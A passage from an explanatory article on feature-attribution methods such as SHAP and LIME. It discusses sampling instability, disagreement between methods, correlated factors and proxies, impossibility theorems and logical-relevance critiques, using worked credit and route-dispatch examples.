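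Larger samples of reference cases reduce the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three factors differed in 49% of pairs with 100 reference cases and in 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, the disagreement almost disappeared once the software used all 313 training cases, but on the German credit data, the top three still differed in roughly 9 to 13% of pairs for neural networks under most sampling methods. For the German credit data, the software also samples 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of factors, so using every reference case removes only one source of randomness.

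The loan applicant Alice, whose explanation changed completely between two runs, comes from the German credit data. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so the decision was not close. Over five runs, six different factors appeared in her top three, and none appeared more than three times. Her four largest scores had medians of 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038, so a small shift was enough to reorder them. But she is an extreme case. For the median applicant in that data set, the same three factors made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

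Near-ties like Alice's also explain why Hwang and colleagues found many cases where the ranking changed although the scores as a whole barely moved. A lender would give Alice a fairer picture by printing her scores, with their range over several runs, than by printing three reasons and leaving out a fourth that was almost as large.

Agreement between runs is not enough to choose a sampling method either. One of the methods Hwang and colleagues tried, K-means, summarises the training data in a small set of representative points. It produced very similar explanations from run to run, but in many settings these were further from the explanation based on the full training data than the explanations from random samples were.

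Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models while keeping the explanation software fixed. On the two smaller data sets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the reference cases did. Some of these changes may reflect real differences between the models, since equally good models can rely on different factors. A lender that retrains its model every month might therefore change the reasons it gives an applicant without changing its decision.

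None of these remedies settles which population to use. As the sample grows, the estimate of safety's share gets closer to 12% if the sample is drawn from all routes, and to 96% if it is drawn from rejected routes.

### Different methods, different answers

Analysts who distrust one method often run another, but the results can conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count in favour of a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Most interviewees paid attention to which factors ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one said that the sizes of scores from different methods are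 not directly comparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement, applied them to six methods on four data sets, and found frequent disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises their results as median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

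How worrying it is when attribution methods disagree depends on whether they were meant to measure the same thing. For the route with *S* = 91 and *E* = 80, a version of LIME that fits a straight line to the ratings themselves would return the coefficients, 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for efficiency, and so rank safety first. SHAP with the usual reference routes ranks efficiency first, with a contribution of 6 against 0.8 for safety. Both rankings are right, because the coefficients measure how sensitive the rating is to each factor, while the SHAP values measure how much each factor contributes to this route's rating relative to the reference routes.

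*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats disagreement as informative only between methods that use the same reference cases and fill gaps the same way. It suggests first making sure that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same factors, then comparing how they fill the gaps and with which cases, and then measuring each method's sampling error by running it with more samples. Only disagreement that remains after these checks counts as a real conflict. Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues counted would probably not remain, but the practitioners they interviewed had to choose between conflicting explanations without such a procedure.

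Even a controlled experiment may not show why two methods differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted ages into bands and recorded how the age score changed. SHAP's age score tended to move with the model's output (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76), while LIME's correlation was about 0.10. One possible reason is that SHAP's scores have to add up to the change in output, whereas LIME's fitted line has a constant term that can absorb the change. Another is noise, because LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. The experiment could not separate these explanations, so LIME's apparent stability may not be much of an advantage.

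*XALIGN* (2026) displays the results of TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side. It treats agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation does not depend on one technique, but not as proof that the explanation is correct. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so they can be expected to agree with each other more often than either does with LIME, and their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with LIME would be.

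*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but an analyst whose model is already in use would still need to decide what the scores should measure.

### Factors that move together

So far the replacement for a missing factor has not had to fit the factors that remain. When factors are correlated, analysts have two main options. Independent filling, which the technical literature usually calls marginal or interventional, draws the missing values from the reference cases without regard to the known ones. Conditional filling draws them from cases that match the known values. If *x*_A stands for the known values and *X*_B for the missing factors, the two definitions of the output for a partial set are

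$$v_{\text{ind}}(A) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_A, X_B)\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(A) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_A, X_B)\mid X_A = x_A\bigr]$$

In these terms, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and used independent filling as an easier approximation.

Suppose the company buys a road rating *R* from a mapping service and feeds it into the dispatch software, but the rule stays 0.8 *S* + 0.2 *E* and does not use *R*. The road rating has equalled the safety rating on every route so far. Both average 90, and both are 60 on the route the system is now rating. Efficiency is unrelated to either, so we can leave it aside.

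With independent filling, learning that *S* = 60 changes the expected output by 0.8 × (−30) = −24. Learning only that *R* = 60 doesn't change it, because the rule doesn't use *R* and the software still draws *S* from all the reference routes. Safety therefore gets a score of −24, and the road rating gets 0.

With conditional filling, learning that *R* = 60 reveals that *S* is also 60, so the expected output falls by 24 before the software brings in safety at all. Whichever of the two comes first receives the whole −24, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

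$$\phi_S = \phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-24) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0) = -12$$

The road rating gets half the effect, even though the rule never uses it. With a weaker correlation, it gets less. If the two ratings have the same spread and a linear relation with correlation ρ, a route 30 points below average on both has a road score of −12ρ and a safety score of −24 + 12ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the road score is −6 and the safety score is −18.

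Janzing and colleagues use an even simpler version of this example to argue for independent filling. Their model returns its first factor and ignores the second, which is always a copy of the first, but conditional filling still gives the copy a non-zero score. They think this is wrong on causal grounds. The numbers entered into a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things those numbers describe. To find out what one input does, an analyst should imagine setting it by hand and letting the others vary as usual. Setting the road rating by hand would never change a route's total, so its score should be zero. On this view, independent filling is the right definition, and researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately are making it worse.

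Conditional filling is meant to avoid the odd inputs that independent filling creates. To calculate the scores above, the software must rate routes with *S* = 60 and *R* = 90, though no such route has ever existed. That does no harm with a simple formula, but a neural network trained only on routes with equal ratings might give any output when they differ. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), earlier work has found that independent filling tests models on such unfamiliar inputs and inflates the apparent importance of correlated factors.

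There is also a question of what counts as a difference between models. Here are three rules that produce the same total on every route the company has ever seen, with the scores of *S* and *R* for the route where both are 60:

| Rule | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 *S* + 0.2 *E* | −24 and 0 | −12 and −12 |
| 0.4 *S* + 0.4 *R* + 0.2 *E* | −12 and −12 | −12 and −12 |
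| 0.8 *R* + 0.2 *E* | 0 and −24 | −12 and −12 |

The three rules can be distinguished with independent filling but not with conditional filling. An engineer has to know which rule is in use, because an error in the mapping service would leave the first rule unaffected but make the third badly wrong. Someone who only wants to know which kinds of route get low totals can ignore the difference as long as the ratings keep matching.

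Chen, Janizek and colleagues put this choice in the title of a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use the same terms. In their own comparison, on credit, health, income and fraud data, conditional filling spread the scores over more factors than the other methods based on real data did, which they attribute to correlations in the data. Independent filling is more relevant to inferring weights from scores, because the weights belong to the model. It is also more common. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases of widely used software make it the default, although some programs also offer another option. The word "SHAP" on a display therefore doesn't guarantee that independent filling was used.

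### Proxies for protected traits

The road example matters most when the unused factor is a protected trait such as gender. Suppose a lender's records include gender, and its model ignores gender but penalises part-time work, which is more common among women. With independent filling, gender scores zero, which is correct in that changing the recorded gender would not change the output. But the zero does not mean that women are unaffected, because the penalty for part-time work applies to them more often.

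With conditional filling, gender gets a non-zero score because it carries information about part-time work. This score can warn readers of that link, which a zero would have hidden, but they could easily take it as evidence that the model uses gender directly. Hwang and colleagues write that high Shapley values for traits such as age or race indicate that those traits play a substantial role in the decision. With conditional filling, that inference also requires checking whether the model itself uses those traits.

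Conditional filling can also make direct discrimination look smaller. If the model used gender itself and ignored part-time work, some of gender's score would move to part-time work. If the two tracked each other perfectly, as the road rating and safety do, half of gender's score would move. An auditor might then blame a policy on working hours for an effect that came entirely from gender.

Lenders often delete the trait from the inputs, and then neither method gives it a score. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino mention the Apple Card, a credit card whose lender appeared in 2019 to give women lower limits than men with similar profiles, even though gender was not an explicit input. Such a pattern would be hard to explain with a list of factor scores, because gender would not be on the list.

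In Ferrara's test, an auditor tries to guess the protected group from people's attribution scores. This avoids the problem because the auditor needs to know the trait, but it doesn't have to be an input to the model. The test can also detect a model that favours a group on one factor and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel in the overall approval rate. But it flags a wide range of models. In a linear model with independent filling, a factor's score is just its value shifted and rescaled. If men and women differ in education and the model uses education at all, an auditor can guess gender from the education scores better than chance.

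Ferrara counts this kind of indirect dependence as unequal treatment. But in the same thesis, Ferrara warns that a correlation with gender may come from a factor that is legitimately relevant to the task, such as education, and offers a separate method for testing whether any dependence remains after accounting for such factors. The scores can't show which factors are legitimate.

### The simulation by Bank of England staff

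In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank of England's model review division, published a simulation of how correlation affects explanations. It appeared on the Bank's staff blog, where posts give the authors' views and not necessarily the Bank's. They generated two kinds of artificial data, one with independent factors and the other with correlated ones, each with 50,000 rows and 50 factors. The correlations were mostly mild, with a median absolute value of about 0.20 and a smaller number of stronger ones, a pattern Cickovic and Serafino consider typical of credit-risk and economic data. In both cases the outcome was a weighted sum of the factors plus random noise.

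On each data set they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They then ranked the factors with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one factor varies. For the top ten factors, they compared each ranking with the ranking of the coefficients that had generated the data. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

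Rank agreement was close to 1 for every method when the factors were independent. When they were correlated, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Factors among the three strongest often dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, and factors with little or no effect moved up. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that under realistic conditions the methods make it harder to identify which factors drive a model's behaviour.

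The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the benchmark is the rule that generated the data rather than the rule each model learned. When factors are correlated, a model can predict well and still divide the weight among them differently from the original rule. An explanation that matched the model's own weights exactly would then score badly on this test.

The problem is easiest to see in the linear regression. With independent filling, a factor's average unsigned SHAP score depends only on its fitted coefficient and how widely it varies, not on its correlation with other factors. If correlation changed the SHAP ranking, the change must have come from the fitted coefficients, from differences in how widely the factors vary, or from a version of SHAP that doesn't use independent filling. Comparing the scores with the fitted coefficients would have shown which. A similar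 check would take more work for the random forest and the neural network because they have no such coefficients.

Importance can also be defined by how much a factor helps to predict an outcome, instead of by the generating coefficients. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three such measures. Marginal importance is the improvement in prediction from using a factor alone, conditional importance is the improvement from adding it after all the others, and Shapley importance is the average improvement from adding it, taken over every order in which the factors can be added. The road rating duplicates the safety rating, so the two have equal marginal importance. Both have zero conditional importance, because either can stand in for the other. Shapley importance splits their shared contribution equally between them. A benchmark built on coefficients would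 count the road rating's share as an error, even though the rating helps to predict the outcome for someone who doesn't know the safety rating.

So the simulation is good evidence against a common use of these methods, which is to train a model, look at the top factors and conclude that they drive the outcome in the world. It provides much less evidence about whether the scores describe the model, which is the question that matters to a customer who wants to know what the dispatch system weighs.

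### Grouping, conditional and causal variants

Cickovic and Serafino suggest that analysts group correlated factors, such as those describing credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and report one score per group. In the road example, if safety and the road rating are added and removed together, the pair scores −24 under both kinds of filling, and all three rules in the table above give the same result. They agree because the breakdown no longer divides responsibility between the two ratings.

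An auditor may need to know whether the model used gender, but couldn't tell from the single score given to a "demographics" group that contains both gender and postcode. The groups also need to be reasonably independent of each other. With 50 factors that are nearly all weakly correlated, there may be no natural way to divide them, and Cickovic and Serafino admit that finding sensible groups can become a research task of its own.

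Conditional filling avoids unrealistic inputs but is hard to carry out. For any subset of known factors, the software must estimate how the missing ones are distributed, and 50 factors have more than a quadrillion subsets. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained fast approximations of each Shapley variant and compared them with slower, more exact calculations. The approximation picked the same top factor 80% of the time for independent filling and 63% for conditional filling. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* finds that the two conditional programs it reviews don't provide reliable confidence intervals for the importance values they return.

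Some evidence suggests that conditional filling gives steadier rankings. When Hwang and colleagues used it on the diabetes data, 83.9% of pairs of runs had the same top three factors, compared with 77.0% for independent filling. They note that the two procedures also differed in other settings, so the gain may not come from conditioning.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that conditioning can't help rank two correlated factors when they have equal effects and interchangeable causal roles, because the data give no reason to put one above the other. In its simulations, two versions of SHAP became stable only once the difference in effects was large enough. The paper cautions that this test used a mode of the standard software and doesn't establish whether conditional scores as defined in theory behave the same way.

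Causal variants use knowledge of which factors influence others. The asymmetric Shapley value, for example, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose the mapping service's road rating determines the company's safety rating. The road rating must then come first, and with conditional filling it receives the whole −24 while safety receives 0. If the influence runs the other way, safety receives −24 and the road rating 0. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends asymmetric values for judging how much genes matter to a medical outcome, where biology gives a plausible order. In its formulas, a factor's score from independent filling is its coefficient times its value, while the conditional and asymmetric scores also depend on how strongly the factors are related.

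Cickovic and Serafino object that most practical projects have no well-founded causal diagram, and a mistaken one can reverse the result, as it would here. Even a correct diagram only helps explain how a low rating came about. The dispatch rule ignores the road rating whether the road rating's score is −24 or 0.

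## Proofs that attribution can fail to describe a model

Attribution scores may not reveal how a model behaves, even after an analyst has settled on the reference cases, the filling method and a large enough sample. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models, the scores for a single case can leave some ordinary questions about the model completely unanswered.

### The impossibility theorems

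The theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the gap between this output and the average one, and also linear. A linear method treats the factors separately whenever the model does. If the output is a sum of one curve per factor, each factor gets the score it would get if its own curve were the whole model. (The curves can bend, so "linear" here describes the method and not the model.) For a model of this kind, the two properties together fix the score of factor *j*:

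$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent filling have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but did not prove one.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider questions about how the output changes when one factor moves a little from its present value and the others stay fixed. For example, a refused borrower may want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic model is affected by a watermark on an X-ray. They treat each question as a hypothesis test, a choice between two claims about the model, such as "raising safety raises the total" and "raising safety lowers it". The user chooses between the claims by applying a rule to the scores for one case. The rule can be as complex as the user likes and can include random choices.

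Two probabilities measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user switches to the second claim when that one is true. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each for the model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 50% on both, and one who always chooses the second claim gets 0% and 100%. Any such guesser's two figures add up to 1. The main theorem states that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do better:

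$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave near the case in either of the ways the user is asking about and continue elsewhere in straight-line pieces. Moderate-sized neural networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, meet this condition because their outputs consist of straight-line pieces. Linear models don't meet it because a straight line can't change direction. The theorem also assumes that some reference cases lie outside the range of small changes the user has in mind, which is nearly always true in practice.

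### Two models with the same score

The idea behind the proof fits in a small table. Suppose a dispatch model uses only the safety rating, the reference route has a rating of 40, and the system is rating a route with *S* = 80. Here are two possible models, with straight lines between the points shown:

| Safety rating | Total in model A | Total in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (reference route) | 30 | 30 |
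| 70 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 (this route) | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 60 | 40 |

In both models, safety gets a score of 50 − 30 = 20. But near the current rating, an extra point of safety adds one point to the total in model A and subtracts one in model B. A customer who takes +20 to mean that the system rewards safety would be right about model A but wrong about model B.

The score depends on the outputs at 80 and 40, while the question is about the outputs between 70 and 90. A designer can therefore choose the model's behaviour near 80 and then set the score by adjusting the output at 40. If engineers changed model A so that a route rated 40 got 45 instead of 30, safety's score would drop from 20 to 5, although the outputs between 70 and 90 would stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a rich class of models, any local behaviour can occur with any score. This still holds when the model adds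 separate curves for other factors, because a linear method then gives safety the same score.

To prove the inequality, let *p* be the probability that the user's rule outputs "falls" when the score is 20. The rule is right about model A with probability 1 − *p* and about model B with probability *p*. The worst-case figures can't be higher than these two probabilities, which add up to 1, so their sum can't be more than 1.

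The slope at the route's own rating would have distinguished the two models, since it is +1 in model A and −1 in model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the slope always shows whether the output is sensitive to a factor, whereas a complete and linear method may not. This reverses a common ranking of the methods. SHAP and Integrated Gradients became popular partly because the slope doesn't reflect the model's behavior further away. They address this by using distant reference cases, but those cases make them unreliable here.

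The theorem also extends to groups of factors, so it covers trade-off rates. Two models can have the same attribution scores, 35 for safety and 15 for efficiency, even though near the route in question one gives up four points of efficiency for a point of safety and the other gives up only a quarter of a point.

### How far the theorems go

"No better than random guessing" describes what a rule can guarantee. Because specificity and sensitivity are defined by the worst model in the class, a rule could be right about nearly every network that a bank or hospital actually trains and still fail the test. The theorem shows that users can't count on the scores unless they know something more about the model, the data or the training, but it doesn't show how often users who rely on them will be wrong.

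The proof also concerns only a single breakdown. Bilodeau and colleagues construct models that are sums of one curve per factor. Bordt and von Luxburg showed that plotting such a model's scores over many cases reproduces each curve. In the table above, routes rated 70, 80 and 90 have safety scores of 10, 20 and 30 in model A and 30, 20 and 10 in model B. These three breakdowns are enough to tell the models apart, but the customer gets only one.

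Bilodeau and colleagues give one result about averages. They consider one-factor models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, which are too simple for the main theorem, and draw *a* at random from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter but fewer than half of the models. For example, with *n* = 2 and *a* = 1, the model is *x*² − *x*, which is rising at *x* = 1. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the output at 1 is 0, the average reference output is 0.6, and the score is −0.6. The proof assumes that the reference values average 0. The statement of the result omits this condition, and without it the signs can differ in a much smaller share of models. A formula with a random coefficient is very different from a trained credit model, so the evidence on typical cases has to come from experiments.

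### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone age) and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and computed attribution scores for 20 test cases. To find the right answers, they ran each network on 20 copies of a case, changing one factor by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

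They asked two questions about each factor. The first was whether raising it would increase the output more than lowering it would, and they answered yes if the score exceeded a threshold. The second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the factor, and for this they used only the size of the score, not its sign. They tried 40 thresholds for each question.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over nearby points, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so a local slope was more informative about them.

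These results are less surprising than they look, because even in a linear model the sign of a raw SHAP score doesn't show the direction of a factor's effect unless one divides the score by the factor's distance from its average. The theorem also covers this correction, since it allows any rule, but the experiments used only thresholds on raw scores.

This explanation fits the finding that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a reference input of all zeros than with one that set every factor to its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues had centred the tables, so zero was the average, and a factor's value minus its reference value could be negative. That difference is never negative when the reference is the minimum, so the sign of the score matches the sign of the average slope. The experiments are good evidence against reading a raw score as advice on what to change, but they don't show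 how well a more careful user would do.

### Factors the decision does not need

Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors criticise SHAP on other grounds. They use a logical standard, under which a factor matters to a decision if it is needed to guarantee that decision.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines a factor's relevance using sets of factors. A set is sufficient if holding its factors at their present values keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other factors take. A sufficient set is called an abductive explanation if removing any of its factors would make it insufficient. It works like an IF-THEN rule with no unnecessary conditions. A factor is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The same factors are relevant if one starts instead from the minimal sets of factors whose change could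 alter the decision.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a tree with only two yes-or-no factors. They adapted it from a textbook and changed the predicted values. To give it a meaning, suppose that the delivery company sets a surcharge as follows:

| Contract | Time of delivery | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Peak | £1.00 |
| Yes | Off-peak | £1.00 |
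| No | Peak | £1.50 |
| No | Off-peak | −£0.50 (a discount) |

A customer with a contract orders at peak time and pays £1. The contract alone guarantees this, so it is relevant and the time of delivery is irrelevant. For the SHAP scores, Létoffé and colleagues treat all four combinations as equally likely. The expected surcharge is £0.75 with nothing known, £1 with the contract known, £1.25 with the time known and £1 with both known. So

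$$\phi_{\text{contract}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1.25) = 0$$

$$\phi_{\text{time}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25-0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.25$$

The factor that determines the surcharge scores zero, while the factor that has no effect on it scores 25p, the full amount this customer pays above the average. The calculation is exact, so neither sampling error nor correlation explains this result.

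The contract's score of zero is an average of two opposite effects. The contract raises the expected surcharge by 25p when the time is unknown, but lowers it by 25p when the time is known to be peak. The time's score comes entirely from the average surcharge for a peak delivery when it is not yet known that the customer has a contract. As in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, outputs for very different cases affect the scores. If the company replaced the off-peak discount with a 50p charge, this customer would still pay £1, but the contract's score would change to −0.125 and the time's to 0.125.

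The problem also affects classifiers. Marques-Silva and Huang describe one with four yes-or-no factors, all set to 0 in the case at hand. Changing the second, third or fourth factor alone flips the decision, and keeping all three at 0 guarantees it. The first factor is therefore irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value of the four in absolute value. Irrelevance here applies only to a particular decision, and the first factor can flip the decision once the fourth has changed to 1.

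### A different function for the same formula

Létoffé and colleagues don't blame the Shapley formula. They blame *v*, the function that assigns a value to each partial set of factors. SHAP uses the expected output, and they propose using a function that records only whether the known factors guarantee the decision:

$$v_a(A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the factors in } A \text{ guarantees the decision} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

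In the surcharge example, *v*ₐ is 1 whenever the contract is known and 0 otherwise. The same averaging over orders then gives the contract a score of 1 and the time a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this function a factor scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renumbering the other possible outputs does not change the scores as long as they still differ from the present one.

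The change also removes an odd result from the safety veto, where SHAP gave efficiency a score of +14.25 on a route that had failed the safety minimum. Under the new function, safety gets a score of 1 and efficiency gets 0, because the low safety rating guarantees the result by itself.

The new scores still aren't weights. Under the rule 0.8 *S* + 0.2 *E*, one has to know both ratings to be sure of the exact total. Each factor therefore scores one half, as it would with any other positive coefficients. A customer would see "safety 50%, efficiency 50%" for a system that counts one point of safety as much as four points of efficiency.

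Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the repair is NP-hard to compute, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected, even for some types of classifier whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. They therefore suggest a version that needs less computation, which uses the share of possible completions that leave the decision unchanged. In practice, one replaces the model with a test of whether the decision stays the same and runs ordinary SHAP software on that test.

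Létoffé and colleagues tested the version that takes less computation on six small decision trees from earlier work on counterexamples, with 112 possible cases in all. In 43 of them, ordinary SHAP software scored some irrelevant factor higher than a relevant one. The new version never did, but it comes with no guarantee, and they note that it can still give misleading scores for yes-or-no classifiers. Because the trees came from a collection of known failures, the 43 cases are little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

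### Objections to logical relevance

SHAP isn't guaranteed to respect logical relevance, and someone who rejects that standard can fairly defend the arithmetic. The scores divide the gap between this output and the average one, and in the surcharge example they divide it correctly according to the formula. But this doesn't help a customer who sees "peak time: +25p" and moves the next order to the evening, because the surcharge will be exactly the same.

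A more serious difficulty is that relevance is all or nothing. A factor that could shift the output by a tiny amount, in a combination that never occurs, counts as fully relevant. In a model that adds up fifty factors, all fifty are usually relevant to the exact output, so the reader learns very little from a list of them. Small changes can be ignored by setting a tolerance, but then which factors are relevant depends on the tolerance, as it does in the surcharge example. Létoffé and colleagues say that they count outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same. Taken strictly, this makes £1.50 the same as £1, so the time of delivery becomes relevant because a peak delivery alone then guarantees the result. Their conclusion holds only with a slightly smaller tolerance, or none.

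*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers some other objections. It responds to the complaint that the definition is arbitrary by pointing out that researchers in logic-based reasoning have used the same one since the 1990s. For readers who would accept only explanations with the fewest possible factors, it proves that a factor irrelevant under the original definition is also irrelevant under this stricter one. It also rejects the objection that the counterexamples may be too rare to matter, because "*no* sound theory can withstand a *single* counterexample", and says that anyone who disagrees should identify the types of classifier for which Shapley values are sure not to mislead.

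A single counterexample disproves the claim that SHAP always ranks the factors a decision needs above those it doesn't. It doesn't show whether the rankings are usually wrong, which a bank choosing an explanation tool would also want to know. The requirement that only irrelevant factors may score zero is also very strict, because even in a linear model, a relevant factor scores zero when it is at its average. But linear models with independent filling offer at least a partial answer to the challenge, because an irrelevant factor has a coefficient of zero, so it always scores zero and can't outrank a relevant one.

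### Recovering known effects

Ragodos and colleagues found that 42% of the business papers they reviewed drew conclusions about the data from the explanation of a model, and another 15% used language that readers could take that way. To test whether such conclusions are sound, the researchers generated data from rules they had written, so they knew the marginal effects, meaning how much the outcome changes with each factor.

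Ragodos and colleagues ran their main test on the simulated loan applications they had also used to try out their correction to SHAP. A linear rule decided the applications of 5,000 applicants, and the neural network predicted these decisions with 86% accuracy. They explained the network's predictions for 100 applicants and compared the scores with the true effects, checking whether each score had the right sign, whether the factors were ranked correctly, and how many of the factors with the largest effects appeared at the top. As a control, they drew random scores from a normal distribution. SHAP did no better than the random scores on signs and rankings. LIME did better than SHAP on all three measures but was not reliable either.

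The scores for one applicant, John, contain two errors that arose at different stages. His credit score had the largest true effect, but SHAP ranked missed payments first. John had none, while the average applicant had about twelve, and a difference that large can produce a large score even when the coefficient is modest. This kind of error comes from the way SHAP works. SHAP also gave a negative score to his being married, although marriage slightly helps an applicant under the true rule. Distance from the average can't explain this error, because a married applicant is above average on that factor and a correct score would have been positive. The network had probably learned the wrong effect, or else the software had estimated the score badly.

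Ragodos and colleagues then repeated the test on 100 simpler data sets, with 3 to 100 independent factors, linear rules and no noise. The networks predicted between 82% and 99% of the outcomes correctly. With more than 20 factors, SHAP gave the right sign less than half the time on average, and LIME only about half the time. The linear formula for SHAP implies a figure near one half even for a perfect model, because about half of all values lie below the average. But LIME's errors must come from the trained networks or from LIME's settings, because Ragodos and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, its coefficients approach those of a linear model as the number of samples grows.

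Ragodos and colleagues compared networks with AUCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99. (AUC measures how well a model ranks approved applicants above refused ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The SHAP and LIME scores came closer to the true effects as the AUC rose, but neither method recovered the effects fully, even at 0.99. A network with only two hidden units predicted almost as well as one with 100, and its explanations were closer to the truth on several measures.

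LIME also improved when Ragodos and colleagues increased its samples from 1,000 to 10,000 and used a much wider neighbourhood, and when they averaged 100 runs. They then tried the remedies on real home-loan applications from a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, treating the coefficients of a published regression as the truth. Dividing each SHAP score by the factor's distance from its average gave significantly better signs for ten of the twelve factors. This comparison is weaker than the simulations because the regression is itself a model fitted to the data. Even after these improvements, Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

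### Which everyday uses are affected

The three arguments hold the scores to different standards:

| | Impossibility theorems | Logical relevance | Known marginal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scores should reveal | How the output responds to a small change in a factor | Which factors guarantee the decision | How each factor affects the outcome in the data |
| What the argument assumes | A flexible class of models and a single breakdown | Factors with a limited set of values, all combinations equally likely | A linear rule behind the data and a model trained on them |
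| Type of evidence | Proof about the worst case | Counterexamples | Simulations |

The breakdown for Alice, the refused borrower, put the credit amount first. If she plans to ask for a smaller loan as a result, she is relying on an inference that the theorems rule out unless she knows more about the model. The lender could tell her more by running its model on a smaller request, a direct check of the kind Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If she wants to know whether the credit amount was a reason for the refusal at all, logical relevance is the closer standard, and the surcharge example shows that a high score doesn't settle the question. A researcher who concludes from the same breakdown that people who borrow more are worse risks makes the mistake that Ragodos and colleagues measured.

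The theorems also cast doubt on the common auditing practice of treating a score near zero as proof that a model ignores a factor. Using a suspiciously high score as a reason to look for a defect is much safer. When LIME gave "Posting" a high score, Ribeiro and colleagues could check the training messages instead of relying on the score.

None of the three arguments affects a dispatcher who wants to know why one route's total is 50 points above the typical route's and reads that safety accounts for 35 of them. Those figures are correct in the original dispatch system, and someone who also knows the rule and the typical ratings can work out the rest. The customer who sees only "safety 70%" doesn't know the rule or the typical ratings, and can't tell from that figure whether an extra point of safety would count for a lot, for a little or even against the route.

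## Testing what a model weighs by changing its inputs

Anyone who can run the dispatch system can find out how much weight it gives an extra point of safety by changing the ratings and recording which route it picks. The impossibility theorems don't affect this direct check.

The tester should first state the claim in a form that a choice could contradict. For example, the claim "The system will give up at least two points of efficiency for one point of safety" would be false if the system turned down a route that was 10 points safer and only 15 points less efficient. "The system puts safety first" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which choices it rules out.

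### The break-even test

Suppose the tester offers the system route P, with S = 90 and E = 50, and a rival with S = 85. The rival's efficiency starts at 50 and rises until the system switches to it. Under the rule 0.8 *S* + 0.2 *E*, route P has a total of 82, so the rival wins when

$$0.8 \times 85 + 0.2\,E > 82, \quad\text{that is, when } E > 70$$

The rival needs 20 extra points of efficiency to make up for 5 missing points of safety, so the trade-off rate is 20 / 5 = 4. That is also the ratio of the coefficients, but the tester didn't need to know the coefficients or even the totals.

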